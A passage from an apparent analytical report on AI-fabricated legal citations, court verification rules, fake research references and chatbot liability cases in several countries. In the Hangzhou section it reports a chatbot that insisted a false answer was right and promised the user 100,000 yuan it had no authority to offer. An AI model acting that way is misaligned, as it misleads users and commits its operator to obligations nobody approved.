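An entry doesn't have to involve a lawyer or a sanction. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral to the bar. An overlapping group of 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000, counting both fines and legal fees.

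Of the 50 decisions from January, 21 ended in a warning, and only five required someone to pay a fine or costs. People without lawyers received 16 of the warnings. News reports about six-figure awards therefore give a misleading picture of what happens to most people caught submitting fabricated citations.

The data are also weak evidence about which AI tools cause the problem. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it may also be the most widely used.

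### Rising totals and falling quarterly counts

The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 4 June 2026, it had 1,545, as *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded, and by 10 October it had 2,184. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November but reports that cases have been falling all year:

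| Period in 2026 | Decisions | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April–June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July–September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October–23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

The two sets of figures are compatible. The total covers every decision Charlotin has found, so it keeps rising even if new decisions become rarer, and he also keeps finding old ones. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only 712 in late December, so about 230 of the decisions added since then must date from before 2026. The quarterly counts also appear to go by the date of the decision, because counts by the date of entry would add up to about 1,620. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a similar split for October, with 1,264 of 2,203 decisions dating from 2026.

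Those late discoveries make the fall less certain. Recent quarters look low partly because Charlotin hasn't yet found all their decisions. When the database reached 912 entries in January, at least 50 were from 2026, so at most 862 were older. He has since found at least 82 more from before 2026. The third quarter of 2026 has 86 fewer decisions than the first, so a similar number of late discoveries could account for much of the gap, although the first quarter may also gain a few. The figure for October and November is the least reliable, even as a daily rate.

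The rapid growth of 2025 seems to have stopped, and a decline may have begun. Courts still issued more decisions in the first 11 months of 2026 than in all earlier years combined. Elrod's statement in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better" was reasonable then, but the later counts don't support it. Rulings come weeks or months after the filings they concern, so a fall in autumn decisions may reflect better filings in spring or summer.

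Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The evidence on models is mixed. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o hallucinated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57%. But Gubailovsky reports, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that a more recent Stanford study found that the newest models hardly ever invent references to academic papers. If the same is true of legal citations, Charlotin could be right about 2026.

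Two other changes would produce the same fall. Judges may have stopped writing about an offence that no longer surprises them, which would keep those cases out of the database. Or the errors may have shifted, as Elrod describes, from invented cases to false quotations and misreadings, which fewer people notice. Counts of decisions can't distinguish either change from a real improvement.

### No rate, and no test of deterrence

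LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares 955 known American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Charlotin also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. But this rate includes only the errors that came to light, and divides them by all cases, including those in which nobody used AI. If lawyers and litigants had used AI in 5% of the cases, the known rate would be one in about 2,100. If also only one error in ten came to light, the actual rate would be about one in 210. Both the 5% and the one in ten are hypothetical, since nobody has the real figures.

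Critics argue that the present penalties don't deter lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 by October 2026. One federal judge wrote that earlier sanctions had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent", and Rodriguez agrees. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised after an earlier fake citation that it wouldn't happen again. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which the lawyer answered a challenge to six fake cases by citing more.

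A rising count of fabricated citations doesn't show whether sanctions deter them, because lawyers' use of AI rose at the same time. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American lawyers in private firms used generative AI at work. Without sanctions, there might have been twice as many fabricated citations. A better test would compare courts that raised their penalties at different times and adjust for how much their lawyers used AI. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that the lack of central reporting makes such trends impossible to see, and calls for the judiciary to publish totals.

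Fines alone seem to be a weak deterrent. If a brief with 30 citations has a 3% chance of containing an invented case, half of all such cases come to light, and every lawyer caught pays the $3,000 median, filing the brief unchecked costs $45 on average. Looking up all 30 citations at $1 each costs $30, so checking is just worthwhile. But only 27% of the American entries involving lawyers record a payment, which reduces the expected cost to about $12. Some of those entries are orders to explain an error, and a fine may follow. Reading all 30 cases at $200 each would cost $6,000, far more than any fine in the usual range would justify.

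Lawyers have other reasons to check their citations. They may lose a client or their licence, and most would rather not mislead a court. A fine also matters less to a large firm than the publicity. Raising the median penalty may therefore prompt less checking than raising the chance of getting caught, for example by having courts run every citation in a new filing through a database.

### Whether one fabricated citation is too many

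The first reason to treat even a single invented citation as intolerable is that it is easy to prevent. The legal writer Bryan Garner argues that an invented citation now suggests that the lawyer relied on a machine instead of thinking, where a bad citation once suggested haste.

The harm also falls largely on the opponents and court staff who must search for the case, and an opponent without a lawyer may not search at all. In *Cojom v. Roblen* (2025), a Connecticut judge stressed this danger because nobody on the other side could have been expected to find the three fake cases, then fined the lawyer $500 for them. The Georgia order shows that a fake everyone misses can decide a case. A rule against even one fake would spare courts from arguing about how many make a pattern.

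Even careful firms can't promise that they will never file an invented citation. At a rate of one in 10,000 citations, a busy firm would file one every couple of years. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and the *Gharavi* court showed similar leniency to someone who had trusted an established legal database.

American courts have also tried automatic punishment before. From 1983 to 1993, Rule 11 required judges to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation. Critics complained that this was too harsh, discouraged lawyers from making new legal arguments, and led to many side disputes about sanctions. The 1993 amendment made sanctions optional again. It also gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing after an opponent objects, a grace period that Rodriguez wants to abolish for hallucinations.

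A severe penalty for every fabricated citation would also weaken the incentive to confess. If one invented case can end a career, a lawyer who discovers it the day after filing has a strong reason to keep quiet. Leniency for candour works only if the penalty for an honest mistake is low enough that confessing is better than risking discovery.

Many people without lawyers don't know that a chatbot can invent cases, and they could lose a home or a job if a court dismisses a valid claim over one citation. In *Grimmer v. Citibank* (2025), a man apologised and admitted that an AI drafting tool had supplied several nonexistent cases. The court declined to pursue sanctions, partly because they would have been disproportionate, but it dismissed his complaint.

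These objections apply more to a fixed penalty than to a fixed response. A court can require anyone who cites an invented case to correct the filing and explain what happened, then set the penalty according to what they had checked and how honestly they answered. It could start with a warning for someone without a lawyer, as judges often do already. For lawyers, the tolerable rate of invented cases should be close to zero, because confirming that a case exists takes so little time. That reasoning doesn't extend to misreadings, which take far longer to find and which careful lawyers can disagree about. Punishing only invented cases gives lawyers a reason to check that a case exists without reading it, a check that every case in the *Fletcher* brief would have passed.

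## Rules that say who must verify citations

American courts agree that whoever files a document must check its citations, but they disagree about whether this requires a separate rule or whether lawyers' existing general duties are enough.

### Relying on existing duties

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most states follow, addressed lawyers' use of AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion derives lawyers' obligations from their existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision, and proposes no new disclosure requirement, as the trial lawyer Baskerville notes in *Rule 11 Is enough*. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if they have tested the tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate. This approach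 allows some error in the unread contracts but doesn't specify how much. Even if all the summaries in a sample of 30 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the AI's citations and analysis and correct any errors.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a rule that, according to the wording Reason published, would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis", for accuracy. If the certificate was false, the court could have struck the document and penalised the signer. The court received 13 comments from judges, professors and practising lawyers, many of whom thought Rule 11 and a similar appellate rule already covered the problem.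 It concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct and posted a reminder on its website instead.

Elrod tells this history in *Fletcher* and lists 11 examples of lawyers caught in the circuit's lower courts, all from November 2024 or later. Existing rules didn't deter those lawyers, but a certificate might not have either. One of the 11, *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, came from the Eastern District of Texas, where a local rule already required lawyers to verify AI output.

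### Rules that name the duty

Several other courts have now put this duty in written rules. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court replaced what it called a "patchwork" of local orders on AI with one statewide rule. It also barred local courts from requiring filers to disclose their use of AI. Connecticut's trial judges adopted a rule in June (Mealey's, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*), and the state's higher courts followed with their own (Law360, *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*).

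In November the Tenth Circuit, which covers six states from Oklahoma to Utah, became the first federal appeals court with such a rule, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Its clerk had told Reuters that lawyers already had a duty to check, but the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings in which they hadn't. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, has a similar rule, *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

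| Court | Who is responsible | What they certify or must do | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, from June 2026 | Anyone who signs a filing | Represent that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, legal fees |
| Connecticut trial courts, from June 2026 | Anyone who files | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI; the signature certifies compliance | Sanctions up to losing the case |
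| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Lawyers and people without one | Certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations | Losing the affected argument or the appeal, striking the document, fines, legal fees |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | The party or their lawyer | Ensure that a responsible person verified whatever AI wrote or changed | Losing the affected argument, striking the document, contempt |

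Pennsylvania may be next to require court filers to verify AI citations. In November 2026, a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court was considering the requirement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). Couloumbis (2026) reports in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* that the aim is to keep "inaccurate, misleading, or fabricated information" out of court.

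Small differences in wording can decide whether a careful lawyer has made a false representation. Florida's signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new line about authorities has no such qualification. If a reputable database supplied a nonexistent case, as in *Gharavi*, a Florida lawyer would have made a false representation however careful she had been. The representation therefore works like strict liability, though the judge could consider her lack of fault and choose not to penalise her. Connecticut filers represent only that they made "good faith, diligent efforts", according to the text that *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* quotes (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026), so the same lawyer could answer there that her representation was true.

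It's less clear what "accurately cited" covers. A citation with the right name, volume and page is accurate in one sense, even if the court didn't decide what the filing says it did. On that reading, Florida requires little more than looking up each case. The Tenth Circuit's rule also covers quotations, so someone has to open each quoted case to check them. To certify honestly under that rule, the lawyer in *Fletcher* would have had to find all 16 invented quotations. The September draft also covered the legal analysis, and checking that properly means reading the cases in full, which takes far more work.

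Another problem is that some of the penalties fall on the client. A prisoner in Oklahoma could lose a sound argument on appeal because an appointed lawyer didn't check a citation. The Tenth Circuit's own Bankruptcy Appellate Panel took a gentler approach in *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025). The panel strikes a filing that contains AI falsehoods but gives the party 14 days to correct it, and can still punish the signer separately. For a first offence this seems much better, because it removes the fake case but keeps the client's argument.

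### The steps in *United States v. Farris*

None of these rules explains how to check citations. The fullest attempt by an appeals court to explain this is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A criminal defendant's appointed lawyer had admitted drafting the appeal briefs with AI. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). *Click, Copy, Counsel*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that the court also referred him to the chief federal judges in Kentucky and to the state bar. These penalties fell mainly on the lawyer, though the episode also delayed his client's case.

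The judges wrote that the duty to verify citations and propositions applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", as Calvert (2026) quotes them in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. They then gave a list of six relevant steps, which they didn't present as complete. From the quotations in EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* and by FBT Gibbons, the list includes:

- reviewing and validating what the AI produced
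- considering whether to tell clients about the use of AI
- adopting firm-wide policies on AI
- billing ethically for work done with AI
- keeping up with local guidelines.

Only the first of these directly concerns a brief's accuracy, and "validating" could mean anything from searching a database to reading every case in full. A firm could adopt a policy and bill honestly and still file an invented quotation. The list is more useful to a disciplinary committee judging whether a firm took AI seriously than to a junior lawyer with a brief due that day.

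A lawyer in Connecticut set out a far more precise standard while apologising for AI errors in a trademark dispute between taco restaurants. According to Mealey's, he told the judge that the duty of verification requires every quotation to be exact, every page reference correct, every parenthetical summary fair and every paraphrase faithful to its source. This standard allows no errors. It's a reasonable goal, but few lawyers could promise to meet it. In the planted-error tests described earlier, even GPT-5 with search tools missed nearly half of the wrong page references.

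Kegler Brown, another law firm, contrasts *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier. Both courts required lawyers to verify AI-generated work, but they differed on how harshly to respond when lawyers don't.

### Opponents, supervisors and local counsel

Courts are starting to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also found the appeal frivolous, which would normally help the other side recover its legal fees. But the court refused to award them because that side hadn't noticed the fabrications either. Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't done at least "a basic cite-check" of his opponent's cases, but didn't sanction him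 because he had cited nothing false himself. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports both rulings and adds that the Seventh Circuit and a federal court in Mississippi have also criticised opposing lawyers.

The harshest result came in the California dispute over custody of a dog. The man's lawyer didn't notice that the other side's letter cited two fake cases. She then put them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. On appeal, the man argued that the judge had relied on cases that didn't exist. The appeals court agreed but held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer hadn't checked the citations. She had by then submitted the fake cases herself, so the penalty wasn't just for missing an opponent's error.

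Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. That objection is fair for fines, because the lawyer who used the AI could have prevented the error most easily, and an opponent's client shouldn't have to pay for someone else's checking. But a careful lawyer reads the other side's main cases anyway, and a second check is worth having. If the author's check misses one invented case in ten and the opponent's independent check misses one in five, only 2% of the inventions reach the judge. Refusing to award fees to an opponent who missed the fakes, as in *Noland*, encourages the second check without treating the opponent as a wrongdoer. Courts could also reliably award costs to lawyers who catch a fake.

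Supervisors have less reason to complain, because they choose who does the work and sign the result. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after what the court called their "extraordinary confession" that they hadn't vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers. Lawyers also can't just leave the checking to a paralegal, according to the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026). That makes sense for misreadings, which take legal judgement to spot, but less sense for invented cases, which a paralegal can catch as well as anyone by searching a database.

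Signing a filing can also have consequences for a lawyer in another state. Calvert describes a Florida lawyer who allowed motions to go forward in Wyoming with eight cases invented by his firm's in-house AI. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge cited that episode when refusing to let him appear in a new case.

Lawyers from out of state usually have to work with local counsel, a lawyer licensed in that court. Local counsel may see a brief only hours before the deadline. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge applied the same duty to all three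 and varied only the penalty. That avoids making local counsel a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, though local counsel usually has time to check that the cases exist even when a brief arrives late.

### People without lawyers

AI is most useful to people who can't afford a lawyer, so a rule that deters them from using it could harm them more than it helps the courts. Baskerville cites a warning in a Duke Law study that judges' AI orders may discourage technology that would widen access to justice. People representing themselves are also less likely than lawyers to know what they are promising when they sign.

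Florida, Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit all apply their rules to people without lawyers, as the Fifth Circuit's proposal would have done. The courts' main reason is that a fake case wastes just as much of everyone's time whoever files it. Elrod notes that people without lawyers aren't immune from sanctions, and cites a Mississippi case in which one had to pay what Amazon spent responding to his fabricated citations.

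The other answer is procedural. Florida's judges must give notice and a chance to respond before they impose a sanction, and they may still educate court users about AI. The 14-day correction period in the bankruptcy panel's order helps people without lawyers even more, because it lets them fix mistakes they didn't know they were making.

Some courts have gone beyond warnings. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), a woman suing her former employer cited 11 nonexistent cases to the Tenth Circuit. Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* reports that the court upheld the dismissal of her claims because she had filed too late and hadn't contested that point. The court also dismissed her appeal as an alternative sanction and ordered her to include a sworn statement in every future filing there. Dismissing the appeal as a sanction made no practical difference, since she would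 have lost anyway, but it would be much harder to justify if the person had a good claim.

The best argument for a written rule also concerns people without lawyers. They account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database, and many have probably never heard of Rule 11. But few will read a book of court rules, so a plain sentence next to the signature line would probably do more good. It would say that chatbots invent cases and that the signer must look up every case cited.

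### What a specific rule adds

A rule for lawyers is justified more by making violations easier to prove than by giving notice of the duty. Under Rule 11, a judge has to decide whether an inquiry was reasonable, while a judge in Florida only has to establish that a cited case doesn't exist. A certificate also puts the filer's account on record at the time of filing, whereas the court in *Fletcher* needed two rounds of questions to get one. This advantage is smaller if the rule applies only to AI output, as Connecticut's does, because a filer can deny having used AI.

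Critics usually object that such rules duplicate Rule 11. Many Connecticut lawyers saw their state's proposed rule as a natural extension of existing duties, according to DeRosa (2026), in *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys*. Baskerville asks why a brief that he drafts with AI, rewrites and signs should be treated differently from one that an associate drafted. No court has ever asked which sentences the associate wrote. Baskerville prefers the approach of Colorado's Supreme Court, which amended its ethics rules in January 2026 to state that technology doesn't diminish a lawyer's responsibilities.

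But he mainly objects to an order that some Colorado judges use, which requires lawyers to identify the pages and lines that AI wrote. After several rounds of editing, he couldn't say which lines those were. Labelling them might also reveal confidential material, because clients send him work they have produced with AI, and courts are still split on when such material stays protected. These are good reasons not to make lawyers label AI text, but they hardly apply to Florida's rule. It doesn't require lawyers to disclose how they wrote the brief, and a careful lawyer who has already looked up the citations can sign it without extra work.

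Rules that define AI go out of date quickly. Connecticut's list of examples, adopted in June 2026, includes Google Bard, which Google had renamed more than two years earlier, and Neeva, a search engine that closed in 2023. The rule still works because it also covers "similar technology". The Eastern District of Texas already plans to change its own rule, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Oklahoma's definition is too broad. It covers any AI that generates "content or data" in response to a query, which could include the search box of an ordinary legal database. The federal judiciary has been struggling with the same problems, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving their project on AI rules.

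Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules reduces the number of fabricated citations. The worldwide count was already falling before the Tenth Circuit adopted its rule, and Henderson reports that Charlotin partly credits greater awareness. A certificate can't show how well someone checked, and the experiments on human review suggest that people are often confident in work that is wrong. On balance I think Florida's version is worth having, mostly because it imposes so little burden. It needs no definition of AI, and it focuses on the one error almost anyone can find.

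### Fabricated references in research papers

Scholarly publishers have had to decide whether a fake reference makes the rest of a document worthless. Courts rarely face this question, since a legal argument may depend on the case it cites, while an experiment can be sound even if a reference in the paper's introduction doesn't exist.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS told *Fortune* in January 2026 that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was not necessarily invalid. That is about as close as a major venue has come to stating a tolerance, although NeurIPS was commenting on whether the errors invalidated the papers, not setting a limit on how many it would accept.

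The preprint archive arXiv is much stricter. Its code of conduct makes each author responsible for everything in a paper, including incorrect references that AI supplied. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains incontrovertible evidence, such as invented references, that they didn't check their AI output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. He reasoned that if authors didn't check the AI output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

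Both positions are defensible, because NeurIPS was asking whether the results were still valid, and arXiv was asking whether the authors could be trusted. The number of fake references should matter to both. One invented reference among 60 could be a slip with a citation manager, but it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for the biomedical paper with 18 fakes out of 30. The type of paper matters too, because a review article with invented sources loses part of its evidence, while a paper reporting a new experiment does not.

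A ban also requires better evidence than a request for a correction does. A publisher that had banned authors based on the first version of İlter's audit, which relied on misread PDF files, would have punished many innocent people. Undetected fake citations are probably the larger problem now, given how many get past arXiv's moderators.

Medical journals have long had the kind of rule that courts are now writing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to verify references against a bibliographic database or the original sources. Medical journals have still published fabricated references. But before accepting a paper, a journal can run the whole reference list through a database and send the paper back until every entry matches a real work, which a court with a filing deadline usually can't do.

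## Liability for false statements by chatbots

Someone who asks a company's chatbot about refunds, or whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal, has not promised to check what it says, unlike a lawyer who signs a court brief. If they sue, a court has to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the victim bears the loss. The result depends heavily on the type of claim, because only some claims require proof of carelessness, and each covers different kinds of harm.

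### Wrong answers to customers

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt relied on what the chatbot said, paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and didn't get the discount.

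The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the speaker owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the listener reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the flights would have cost with the discount, plus interest and fees.

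Rivers had to find that Air Canada was careless, but he had almost no evidence about how careful it had been, since the airline told him nothing about the nature of its chatbot. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation for it. A company with test records and a low measured error rate might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care, in which case its customer would get nothing.

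The decision also carries little authority. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley told a mailing list for academics that it analysed the problem "rather superficially". Air Canada mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but never produced them. In the same mailing list exchange, Low asked whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). The case leaves that question open.

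A much higher court has since agreed that a chatbot's statements count as those of the company that uses it. A chatbot used by Aesthetify, a German company that sells beauty treatments, wrongly described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as medical specialists. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, bars the company from calling the doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery unless they have completed the training. It also bans two other specialist titles outright.

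According to ZWP online, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct, so the company couldn't distance itself from them as it could from a third party's. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that a misleading answer is therefore the company's own breach of competition law. The consumer association didn't need to find a patient who had lost money. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) sees this ruling and the one in Moffatt as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot like any other text on a website. The Hamm ruling wasn't final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

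### Defamation suits in the United States

Defamation is a false statement to someone else that damages a person's reputation. In American cases over chatbot statements, the victim must also prove fault. Private individuals usually have to show negligence, while public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

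*Walters v. OpenAI* tested these rules on a chatbot. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and doubted the claim from the start. Within 90 minutes he knew it was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial, on three independent grounds:

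- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact. He knew that ChatGPT made things up, and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters could not prove negligence or actual malice.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The ruling on negligence matters most for error rates. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short. He offered none, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent errors industry-leading.

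AEI, an American think tank, expects the ruling to encourage other developers to make similar efforts. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, and so will probably always meet it. Both are plausible, because a fault rule based on industry practice encourages developers that lag behind to catch up with the leader but gives the leader little reason to improve.

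Walters v OpenAI is a weak guide to harder cases. The false statement reached only one reader, who rejected it before acting on it (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Tedone thinks a similar claim would also struggle in England, where the victim must show serious harm to their reputation.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims that readers believed the false statement about it and that it lost a measurable amount of business as a result. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government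 had ever sued it. The company sued Google in a state court in March 2025, and Landymore reports that Google then had the case moved to a federal court.

Two other suits against Google have survived early attempts to end them. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case go ahead on ordinary defamation principles and put off the new questions about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One of those questions is whether Google deliberately built bias against Starbuck into its model. Starbuck says the chatbot told him this, though he also accuses it of making things up. The judge declined to dismiss that theory before seeing any evidence. Starbuck also sued Meta over a chatbot's statement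 that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but he dropped that case.

The other suit concerns what happens after a victim complains. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence. The error may have come from confusing him with the prisoner he had informed on. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them.

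If Keene can prove that, the reasoning in *Walters* would help Google much less. A developer that knows 2% of its model's answers are wrong doesn't know which ones. Once someone points out a false sentence about a particular man, the developer can block it, and it is hard to see how a developer using reasonable care could let it keep appearing for months.

### German orders that need no fault

German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding that it was careless. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued such an order against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The claim had appeared on Grok's account on the social network X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

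The fullest reasoning so far is in LG München I (2026), a Munich court's judgment of 28 May 2026. When someone typed a publishing house's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search answered "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed signs of the alleged scam, and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated firms. None of the linked pages connected them to those firms, and the source listed first was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

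Since 2018, search engines in Germany have been liable for the pages they link to only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they can't check the whole internet. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. Google had produced a new statement in its own words, and it could have compared that statement with the pages it drew on. People can also search the web without the summaries. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because none of the linked websites had made the claim.

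Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google had announced an appeal. Google told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews give accurate information, according to Security Management. That may well be true, but it concerns the average error rate, and the court was considering particular false statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary and only the theory of liability unusual.

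The order only forbids Google to repeat a list of specific statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 each time, and awards no damages. German courts fine companies only for culpable breaches of such orders, so Google might avoid a fine if it installed a good filter and a forbidden statement still got through once. The court also rejected the part of the claim about the summary's statement that the publisher worked with a debt collector. That statement wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publisher hadn't shown that it was false.

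In its ruling, the court accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight when an algorithm produced the opinion and the supposed facts behind it were untrue. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free speech protection.

### Unavoidable error in Hangzhou

A Chinese court has gone furthest in treating some error as unavoidable. In 2025 a chatbot gave a user false information about a university's campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

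The court rejected the claim in a ruling publicised in January 2026. It held that a chatbot can't make a legally binding promise, and that the company had not authorised this one. It classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so China's strict product liability rules didn't apply and the user had to prove fault. The judges reasoned that current technology can't eliminate hallucinations, that a provider can't foresee or control every answer, and that strict liability could hold back innovation. For ordinary inaccuracies, the provider had only to warn users clearly and take the usual technical steps to improve reliability. The court found that it had done both, and that the user had shown no actual loss.

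This result is easier to defend than the argument that such errors are unavoidable, because a web search could have confirmed where the university's campuses are. The stronger reason is that nobody would reasonably rely on a chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan, whereas an airline's customer has good reason to believe what the airline's website says about refunds.

### What a disclaimer does

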